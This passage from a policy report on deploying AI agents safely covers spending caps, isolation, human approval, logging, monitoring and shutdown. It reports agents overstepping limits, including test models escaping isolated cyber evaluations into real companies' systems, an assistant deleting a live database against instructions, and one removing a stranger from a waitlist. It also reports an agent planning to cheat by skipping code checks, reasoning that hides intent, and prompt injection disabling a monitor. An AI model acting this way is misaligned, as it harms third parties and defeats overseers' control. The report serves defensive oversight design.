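A spending cap limits financial loss. If the shop allowed refunds of up to $100 each but set no daily total, a faulty agent could pay out thousands of small refunds overnight. A daily cap of $2,000 would limit the loss to that amount. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, sets a maximum total before its payroll agent starts each monthly run. Secure hardware checks every action against this and other limits and blocks anything outside them. Individual payments still need to be checked, because a cap alone would not catch two employees' salaries that had been swapped.

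Time limits stop an agent from running unattended for longer than anyone intended. Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent should pause at intervals until a human reviews its work and lets it continue. Limiting retries serves a similar purpose. Cyber Sierra's agent for filling in security questionnaires stops if its answer still fails automatic checks after three rounds, according to IMDA.

The shop can limit refunds by writing "never refund more than $100" in the agent's prompt or by making the payment system reject larger ones. The model may not follow the written instruction, as with OpenClaw, but the payment system will block the refund regardless of what the model has read. Rabanser and colleagues cite a programming assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Software that denied the assistant permission to delete the database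 could have prevented the loss.

A limit in software needs a precise rule, and "do not reveal anything confidential" is hard to turn into one. A deployer may need a second model to judge such cases. As Shavit and colleagues point out, an agent might also get around a software limit by persuading a person to do what it cannot. The deployer should therefore control whom the agent can contact.

Limits on what an agent may do also need testing. The property company City Developments hired the consultancy Knovel to check whether its internal agent withheld data from employees who lacked permission to see it. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden subjects. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

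### When isolation failed

Isolation means running an agent where it cannot reach live systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had entered the live systems of outside organisations. The tests measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so both companies had turned off safeguards that protect their public products and were relying on isolation to prevent harm.

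Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Anthropic assumed that the environments had no internet connection and told the models so, but the connection was open. A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In the most damaging case, a model obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

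The most basic missing precaution was checking the internet connection before the tests began. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack, and no monitor was ready to stop a run in progress. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, but a false claim may lead the model to conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the simulation.

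Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These rates may not carry over to real systems or to ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

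OpenAI had tested the isolation of its models. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" whose only network access was to an internal service for installing software. The company assumed this kept the models off the internet, but the service itself had internet access, and the models exploited previously unknown flaws in it. They eventually entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

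There was no further barrier that would hold if the software service failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. Its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. One team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance.

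Impossible tasks also contributed. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that a task is solvable before they set it. Ordinary deployers cannot guarantee this, because customers will sometimes ask for things an agent cannot properly do. Deployers therefore need to give the agent an acceptable way to stop.

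### Default behaviours

An agent's default behaviour is what it does when its instructions do not cover a situation. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents should normally assume users do not want to spend money, and should choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. An agent should ask the user when their intention is unclear and the answer would change what it does. NCSC-NZ similarly recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human.

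An Australian case shows why "least disruptive" has to include disruption to other people. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a news report in which a user asked an assistant to book gym classes. The assistant booked further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The user got what they had asked for but had not explicitly approved the method. A better default would have been to report that no place was available and leave the list alone.

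A deployer can test an agent's default behaviours by including requests it should not complete. The refund agent might receive a message without an order number, a description that fits two orders, or a demand the policy does not allow. Each test needs a correct response, such as asking the customer a question or referring the case to staff. Otherwise the agent could score well by completing every request it receives.

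Current agents cannot reliably judge when to change course. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks in which the right decision was to continue, divert or stop. On every task that required a diversion, 11 of the agents made at least one wrong decision across their three attempts. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, but deployers should still test for this behaviour.

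However, an agent that asks too many questions is tiresome to use, and its questions may lead users to reveal private information. Shavit and colleagues also warn that a better understanding of users doesn't guarantee better behaviour, because some AI systems tell people what they seem to want to hear. A sensible default would be for the agent to ask when the answer affects money, other people or anything irreversible, and otherwise to take the cautious option and tell the user it has done so.

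### Widening use in stages

Even a careful deployer will miss some faults before launch. If an agent fails once in 1,000 requests, 300 test runs have a 74% chance of showing no failure. Launching in stages lets the deployer find such faults while they affect few people.

According to IMDA, Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) introduced the programming agents Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026, after testing for common failures and attacks. At first, only GovTech employees could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. GovTech also blocked connections to MCP servers, which link agents to outside tools and data.

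During this first phase, GovTech set up central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved servers, then tested the controls with trial attacks. In the second phase, it is extending the agents to programmers in other government agencies, and later to outside contractors. It is also adding tools gradually, starting with the design program Figma. Because the changes are gradual, investigators know where to look first if a new fault appears soon after one of them.

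GovTech also relaxed some controls based on its experience in the first phase. Users can now let agents run certain commands in a sandbox, an enclosed area of the computer, without the agents asking for approval each time. This gives the people who approve actions fewer requests to consider.

IMDA does not report any failure rate GovTech had to reach before expanding. A code should ask deployers to set such conditions in advance, because it is tempting to relax them once users are waiting. The refund agent might begin by drafting decisions for staff to send, then pay refunds under $20 by itself after 1,000 drafts with no serious error. The deployer should also decide when to move the agent back a stage. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping earlier versions so an organisation can return to one that worked.

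### Why deployers skip these steps

Thorough testing takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues needed 10,140 runs for each model they tested. If one of the shop's staff took five minutes to check each test refund, 300 runs would take 25 hours and 3,000 would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Automatic checks are faster, but somebody has to write them and build a realistic copy of the shop's systems. A model update may mean running all the tests again.

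Tight permissions also make an agent less useful, because it stops more often and staff have to grant access whenever the job changes. In one of NCSC-NZ's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments. The broad access saved work until the attack, so the decision would have looked sensible.

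Delay can be the largest cost. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk model training for several weeks, and OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. A smaller company may forgo savings while it tests. Dayos's support agent cut the company's software licensing costs by $121,000 a year, so each month of further testing would have cost the company about $10,000. Competitors that launch sooner add to the pressure to avoid delay.

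Testing takes the deployer's time and money, while a poorly tested agent may harm somebody else, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list. A code can ask deployers to publish how many test runs they made, how many failed and what the agent has permission to do, which would make skipped tests easier to notice.

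## Keeping human approval from becoming a formality

Requiring human approval for a risky action works only if the approver notices when something is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, makes this less likely, especially when the system has worked well before. So does approval fatigue, which sets in when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Better agents can make the problem worse, because someone who has approved 500 sound requests has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

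### Which actions need approval

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as editing sensitive data, permanently deleting records, sending messages and making payments. It also recommends approval for actions that could create legal liability and for behaviour that is unusual for the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Shavit and colleagues ask whether a user should always have to approve a legal contract. A code could reasonably require this, since a contract gives the other side rights that the user cannot cancel alone.

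Drafters can overlook harm to third parties if they think only about the user's interests. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list did not harm its user. Deployers should therefore also require approval before an agent takes something away from a third party.

These rules may produce few approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that the company's customers had built on Claude models, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would ask for approval of an irreversible action less than twice a day on average. However, a Claude model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can undo many changes. An agent that answers customers by email would have to ask far more often.

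### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement and cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. The table applies IMDA's levels to the online shop's refund agent.

| Level | What the person does | Example |
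|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | Staff approve each search, refund and reply |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | Staff approve every refund and rewrite some replies |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | Staff approve refunds of $20 or more |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing but may audit the work later | Staff check a sample of last week's refunds |

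One agent can work at several levels, as Dayos's IT support agent does. When a fix needs an engineer's approval, the engineer first receives a summary of the likely cause. For routine requests, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects. That employee can tell whether a password reset worked, but Dayos also counts requests for system access as routine, and an employee who wants access is a poor judge of whether they should have it.

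CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, has different approval rules for different types of action. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. Users can loosen the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project that involves passwords or live systems. If a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again. IMDA gives the example of a developer who has allowed a command that downloads documentation, when a later version of the command also writes an unexpected file.

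### What the approver needs to see

IMDA advises deployers to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, since people struggle to understand long logs. CodeBuddy therefore adds a plain explanation to complicated commands. For example, it describes one long line of database code as a command that will copy the database, compress the copy and save it under today's date, without changing the original.

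Such an explanation can mislead if the agent has misunderstood the command or an attacker controls the agent. IMDA warns that even a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. The deployer's software should therefore take essential facts, such as the amount and the recipient, directly from the proposed action. A request from the refund agent might read: "Refund $84 to the card ending 4410. The parcel arrived 12 days ago and the policy allows returns for 30 days. You cannot recall this payment."

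A yes-or-no choice is enough for a simple action. When an agent proposes a long plan, the approver may need to edit it, and IMDA suggests asking for written reasons when the risk is high. Ant International, a payments company, is trying out a system in which staff read and correct a plain-language description of an agent's workflow before software turns it into code. A deployer still needs checkpoints for approval later in the task, because the agent may depart from the plan or conditions may change.

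The approver also has to understand the subject. IMDA notes, for example, that people who create software by describing it to an agent may lack the expertise to judge the result. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains recruiters to recognise cases its agents handle badly, such as applicants with unusual careers.

### Review times and unanswered requests

There is no agreed length for a review. Shavit and colleagues mention minimum review times as one possible safeguard. A delay before the "approve" button works might stop some reflexive clicks, but it cannot make anyone read the request. Limiting the workload may be more useful. If careful staff need three minutes to check a refund, one person can check 20 in an hour and could only meet a target of 200 by skimming.

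IMDA recommends that the system refuse an action if nobody answers the approval request, or if the action is of a new kind that no approval rule covers. Refusal can leave a task half finished, for example if an agent has cancelled a customer's old booking and is waiting for permission to make the new one. The agent should therefore ask before the first irreversible step. Deployers can send urgent requests to a second approver, and they should make old requests expire, because the price or the policy may have changed by the time the user replies.

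### How often approvers catch a bad request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

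The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so it is hard to say whether ordinary users would catch more or fewer dangerous commands. Even if they caught three times as many, they would still miss most of them.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most individual approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

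In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Stronger evidence is that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users engage more with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents, though some rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern.

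Supervision also changes with experience. In its earlier study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary, instead of approving each action beforehand.

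Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not show how many harmful actions users prevented. Watching is also a poor substitute for approval when an action is irreversible, because the user may interrupt too late.

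Outside the AI companies, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of code written by humans did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

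The agents may have improved during those months, which would make more approvals reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality. They lean towards habituation as the explanation, where people inspect less after repeated good experiences, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a sensible reviewer might also comment less on better code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same dataset, suggests that the shift towards approval may be small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

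Automation bias is much older than these products. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's change, recounts a 1999 flight-simulation experiment. When an automated aid failed to raise an alert, people who had the aid missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for people working without one.

### Reviewing fewer actions more carefully

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, two of them harmful, and one person has an hour to review its work. The reviewer can spend 18 seconds on every action, or three minutes on each of the 20 riskiest. The table uses invented rates to show the arithmetic. The hurried reviewer catches 30% of the harmful actions they see, and the careful reviewer catches 90%.

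| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Share caught | Caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| The 20 ranked riskiest, with a good ranking | 1.5 | 90% | 1.35 |
| The 20 ranked riskiest, with a poor ranking | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.2 | 90% | 0.18 |

Carefully reviewing the top-ranked tenth of actions catches more than twice as many harmful ones as skimming everything if the ranking is good, but fewer if it is poor. If *s* is the share of harmful actions that the ranking puts in the top 20, the careful reviewer catches 2 × *s* × 0.9 a day. Skimming catches 0.6, so careful review does better only when *s* is above one third. A deployer that wants to review selectively therefore needs evidence that its ranking puts more than a third of the harmful actions in the top 20, and preferably far more.

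Rankings can fail in predictable ways. If the shop ranks refunds by size, an attacker can split a $1,000 theft into 100 payments of $10 that each rank low. The ranking may also put a new kind of error near the bottom because nobody thought of it. Some harmful actions also do more damage than others, so a reviewer who catches one large fraudulent payment may do more good than one who catches ten wrongly worded emails.

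The shop could also check a few low-ranked actions at random, but this is a slow way to find a fault in the ranking. Even with the good ranking, the other 180 daily actions include an average of 0.5 harmful ones. A careful reviewer who checks ten of the 180 at random each day would catch a harmful one about once every 40 days. An automatic check can cover all 180, and the shop can test both the ranking and the reviewer by planting errors.

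### Auditing the approvers

IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent makes few bad proposals. In the example above, a perfect reviewer of all 200 actions would reject only two, an override rate of 1%. To interpret the rate, an auditor needs to know how many proposals were bad.

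Response time is also ambiguous. IMDA treats very fast responses as a possible sign of fatigue or automation bias. But in the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between the submission of code and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, even as reviewers wrote fewer comments. The code was probably waiting in a queue for most of that time. An auditor should measure how long the request was open on the approver's screen, though the approver may have been doing something else while it was open.

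Comparing approvers can show whose decisions to check more closely. IMDA recommends looking for people whose decisions differ greatly from the norm, and Yu and colleagues suggest a second look at long runs of approvals by the same person. They also suggest rotating reviewers and showing each reviewer the changes in their approval rate alongside the defects that later appeared in the code.

Deployers can measure the catch rate directly by planting requests that an attentive person should refuse and recording the answers. As in Anthropic's experiment, approving a planted request must not cause real harm. The requests should contain errors the agent could plausibly make, such as a refund to the wrong customer, and should appear both early and late in a shift.

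A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The test will also overstate the catch rate if planted errors are much more common than real ones, because people look harder when they expect to find something. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. If catch rates fall late in the day, the employer should first shorten the queue, since warning individual staff will not make it feasible for them to read 200 requests.

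Planting false requests in a private subscriber's account could confuse the person and damage their trust. A deployer of consumer agents can instead recruit paid testers and publish the percentage of false requests they catch, by type. A code could require this before the deployer cites user approval as a safeguard.

### Default approvals in consumer agents

OpenAI's dots start some tasks without being specifically asked, so an approval request may arrive when the user is thinking about something else. In *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, Keverenge (2026) gives the example of a dot with a standing assignment to watch an internet bill. The dot could report a price rise and look for a better deal. Its approval request might come weeks after the original instruction, so it should remind the user what they asked for.

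OpenAI lets users write rules for their dots and has a separate approval step for purchases, which Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can approve through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. In the example of the discounted television, the approval step comes after the dot has checked the store's policy. This order is sensible because reading a policy doesn't commit anyone to anything.

One of OpenAI's earlier agents, Operator, shows why purchases need human approval. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist in February 2025. A later agent in ChatGPT asks before making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. Users can also interrupt it and take control of the browser.

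*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots compete with Meta's agent, Muse. Companies in this market have a reason to interrupt customers as little as possible. A code could set a common minimum, with approval on by default for purchases, contracts, messages to strangers and permanent deletions, so that no company could win customers by dropping these approval steps.

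### What users can do

Users can reduce the number of decisions they have to make by sharing less with an agent. An agent that compares internet prices does not need access to a bank account. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. If the manager allows it, a user can share only the login for one shop. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, so a user could copy a dot into one conversation without giving it access to the whole mailbox. IMDA suggests that agents let users take over to type in passwords and other sensitive details.

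Users should include limits as well as goals in their instructions. An agent told to "buy a dozen eggs" could spend $31 and still meet the goal. The user could instead write "Buy a dozen eggs for no more than $8 including delivery, and ask me if you can't", which caps the price and has the agent check back if it can't stay under the cap. If the product has a spending setting, the user should enter the limit there too.

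After the task, the user should check the result itself. An agent's message that it has cancelled a subscription is weaker evidence than the company's confirmation email or next month's bank statement. Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions users can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Users then have time to catch a mistake, as long as they check before any refund period ends.

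Users also need to keep the skills that let them notice mistakes. IMDA warns that new staff often learn through the simple tasks agents are taking over. Staff who never learn to do the work may be unable to judge an agent's output, or to carry on when the agent breaks down. IMDA advises employers to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough practice to keep them. The shop could have each employee handle ten refunds a month without the agent, then compare their decisions with what the agent would have done. This takes up some of the time the agent saves, but it also provides fresh test cases.

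A private user can also keep in practice on a small scale, for example by comparing prices without the agent now and then. Requiring this in a code would be excessive. Employers have more reason to pay for practice, because they rely on their staff to supervise the agent.

### Whether approval mainly shifts the blame

Critics argue that human approval often protects the company more than the public. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, Green concluded that low-level oversight mainly creates compliance on paper and shifts blame to whoever clicked "confirm". Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a human involved can assign liability as well as make a system more reliable. A deployer might therefore keep an approval step that catches almost nothing, because each click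 gives the company a defence.

Anthropic's experiment supports this criticism for one common kind of gate. If about 95% of people approve a clearly dangerous command after 50 requests, it is unreasonable to treat their approval as an informed decision. Unlike the person approving, the deployer controls how many requests it sends and how it words them, and can measure the result.

The criticism is weaker for rare and well-explained requests. The user who asked for cheesecake supplies would probably have refused a request that read "Buy a non-refundable plane ticket to Japan for $1,400". Removing approval for such requests because it fails for others would remove an effective protection that takes little effort.

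A code can keep useful approval requests without letting deployers use bad ones to avoid responsibility. It could say that a user's approval reduces the deployer's responsibility only if the request stated the action and its main consequences, the user had a real chance to refuse, and tests showed that most people catch the kind of error involved. The deployer should have to prove all three, since it holds the records. The user's approval should not weaken a third party's claim against the deployer, because the third party never saw the request.

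## Recording, monitoring and stopping agents

Agents take most of their actions without anyone's approval, so people can find mistakes only if those actions are recorded. Shavit and colleagues recommend that deployers give users a log of what their agents did. A log can cover far more actions than a person could be asked to approve, because the agent doesn't have to wait.

### What an action log must contain

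If the online shop's refund agent pays $84 to the wrong person, a log entry reading "payment tool used, 10:02" confirms that the agent paid someone but leaves out whom it paid and why, which an investigator needs to know. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the similar example of a database query whose log entry omits both the question and the data returned, so the action is logged but nobody could reconstruct it from the entry.

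For the refund, an outsider would need answers to these questions:

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | The agent's identifier, the user, the permission in force and any approval |
| What did the agent read? | The customer's message, the order and the refund policy as they stood at the time |
| What did it do? | The tool it used, the exact amount and the recipient |
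| What happened next? | The payment system's reply, and the order's status before and after |
| What software was running? | The versions of the model, the prompt, the tools and the surrounding software |
| In what order? | Times, and a reference number that links entries in different systems |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends most of these items. It calls for a log for each component of the system, because the fault may lie in the software around the model. It also suggests keeping technical settings so that investigators can rerun the event, though NCSC-NZ warns that a rerun may turn out differently.

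A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops internet standards, sets a lower minimum. Its seven fields include the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the action requested and the time. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) points out that a later version still doesn't require the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. The shop's log could therefore meet the minimum without showing who received the $84.

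*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of logging. Developers of agents build the logging system, including a view for users, and deployers adapt it to their setting and protect the records. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps the records consistent.

### Who keeps the log

The software that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's log, so a fault or an attack can corrupt both. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which handles all its external email, shows four. The signature authenticates the three entries but can't show whether the agent left one out. The gateway's record doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth email, because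 a person may have sent it from the same account.

Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in an agent's log. A hash chain links entries so that later changes become visible, but it detected none of the 28 when it covered only the log that the agent's own software kept. A log kept outside that software revealed all of them.

Deployers should send important actions through a system the agent doesn't control, and regularly compare that system's records with the agent's. The shop could use the payment provider's records. A single unapproved email would disprove the firm's claim that a person approves every email, so the firm needs a complete list of emails from an independent source to prove it.

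NCSC-NZ advises organisations to run agents where they cannot write to logs, and to hold any request to delete records until a human has reviewed it. When a task passes between companies, no single log covers all of it. Another draft from the IETF (2026) would have each participant keep its own record, and an independent third party could optionally keep one too.

### How long to keep it and who may read it

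According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the EU's AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include some software for screening job applicants, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The Act will also require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, according to Zhao, from 2 December 2027 for one group of uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

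Six months may be too short because some harms take longer to appear, a problem *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) raised. The shop might discover a pattern of false refunds only when it prepares its annual accounts. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a standard period, extend it if an investigation needs the logs, and set a longer period from the start for agents that handle money. As of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage, which would leave an investigator dependent on the customer's records.

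Details in a log that help an investigator can also harm the people they describe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers because it may hold the whole task and personal data the agent retrieved. Deployers can encrypt sensitive fields, restrict access by purpose and delete records on a schedule.

They can also show different people different parts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes separate views for users, developers, auditors and people the agent has affected. If the refund agent wrongly closed a customer's claim, that customer would see the action, the stated reason, the company responsible and how to seek a remedy, but nothing about other customers.

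### What written reasoning can show

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This can reveal a mistaken goal before any damage occurs. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote down a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. The action log would have recorded the skipped checks, but the reasoning showed that the agent skipped them deliberately.

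The text may still omit what drove a decision. Researchers used to show this mainly by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentioned it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases without planted hints in which the reasoning left out important parts of the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models appeared to explain themselves honestly but omitted key factors.

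Newer models may be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra this way, and that the model can do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Google called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Penalising a model during training for writing down bad intentions may also teach it to hide them.

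Shavit and colleagues expect an agent that is asked to explain itself afterwards to make up a plausible account, so asking it does not solve the problem. Investigators should treat the agent's written reasoning as a lead and check it against other records. If the refund agent wrote "the customer has returned the parcel", they can check the warehouse's records to see whether the parcel arrived.

A monitor can also miss a problem in text it can read. In one case study in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common answer, even though it had the correct answer. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. If the difference is small, a deployer has little basis for advertising readable reasoning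 as a safeguard.

### Automated monitoring and what it costs

Nobody can read every log entry of an agent that works all day. A deployer or user can have a second AI system check the agent's actions, and its reasoning if available, against what the user asked for. Simpler software can flag preset warning signs, such as an attempt to open forbidden data or the same tool call repeated many times in a minute.

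IMDA recommends deciding in advance what each alert should trigger. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one pauses the agent until someone has looked at it. For a catastrophic malfunction, the deployer may need to shut the agent down and switch to a fallback.

Shavit and colleagues estimate that checking all of an agent's output with the same model could double the computing bill, and a monitor that writes out its own reasoning would cost more still. A smaller model is cheaper and may miss things, but it could still work well because recognising a bad action can be easier than carrying out a good one. Because monitoring adds to costs, deployers that compete on price have a reason to do less of it.

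Monitoring also reduces privacy if the deployer has to store sensitive sessions to check them. People who know that a company reads their agent's work may censor themselves, even when the monitoring is only meant to protect them. Shavit and colleagues also worry that governments, especially authoritarian ones, could use monitoring to control people. A code can limit this by listing what a monitor may look for and barring other uses of the data.

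### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Take 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9;
- false alerts: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8, or about 200.

Only about one alert in 23 is real. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each of the 209 alerts needs more than ten hours and may well stop paying attention, as people do with approval requests. Reviewing only the alerts is still far better than checking all 10,000 actions, which would take 500 hours.

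The deployer could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose it then wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless actions and catches 60% of harmful ones. The reviewer gets about 26 alerts, six of them real, and finishes in under an hour and a half. But the monitor now misses four harmful actions instead of one. That many misses might be acceptable for badly worded emails but not for large payments, so deployers should set the sensitivity separately for each kind of action.

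False alarms matter more if every alert stops the agent. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it would interrupt about 64% of harmless 50-step tasks at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Users would soon want to turn it off. A deployer can reduce the interruptions by running a slower, more careful check on each alert before stopping the agent, at least where a short delay does no harm.

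### When the agent and its monitor fail together

A monitor is most useful when it fails on different occasions from the agent. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks and the monitor independently misses a tenth of those failures, then 0.1% of tasks go wrong unseen. Now suppose that half of the agent's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor. The monitor misses all of that half and a tenth of the rest:

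1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55%.

Over 10,000 tasks, the number of unseen failures rises from 10 to 55. Improving the monitor so that it missed 1% of the remaining failures instead of 10% would only reduce the total from 55 to about 50.

Prompt injection can cause this kind of joint failure. Shavit and colleagues describe malicious text that takes over an agent and then, when the monitor reads the same text, takes over the monitor and prevents it from reporting anything.

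The deployer can run the monitor on a different model from the agent so that the two share fewer weaknesses, although similarly trained models often have the same ones. It can also show the monitor only the user's request and the proposed action, not the web page the agent read. The monitor then has less evidence but is harder to hijack. An attacker can't use text on a web page to override a fixed spending cap. NCSC-NZ recommends several independent monitors that check the agent's reports against system logs.

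To measure how often an agent and its monitor fail together, a tester can plant attacks and count how many of those that succeed against the agent also keep the monitor from raising an alert. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that deployers who call a result "verified" should identify the checker and its evidence, and disclose any assumptions the checker shares with the agent.

### Shutting an agent down

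Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is scheduling a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when somebody stops it. If the agent merely disappears, two people expect a meeting that may never happen. Suppose it has also started a second agent to reserve a room. A careful shutdown would go as follows:

1. **Revoke credentials.** The deployer withdraws the agent's access to email and the calendar. Under the IETF's draft, connected services must enforce the withdrawal without undue delay and stop relying on permissions they stored earlier.
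2. **Halt actions.** The deployer cancels the three unsent invitations and checks the mail server in case one has just gone out.
3. **Stop sub-agents.** The room-booking agent has to stop too. The deployer can find it only if the system recorded which agents the first one started. NCSC-NZ also recommends time limits on delegated permissions, so that an agent nobody remembers eventually loses its access.
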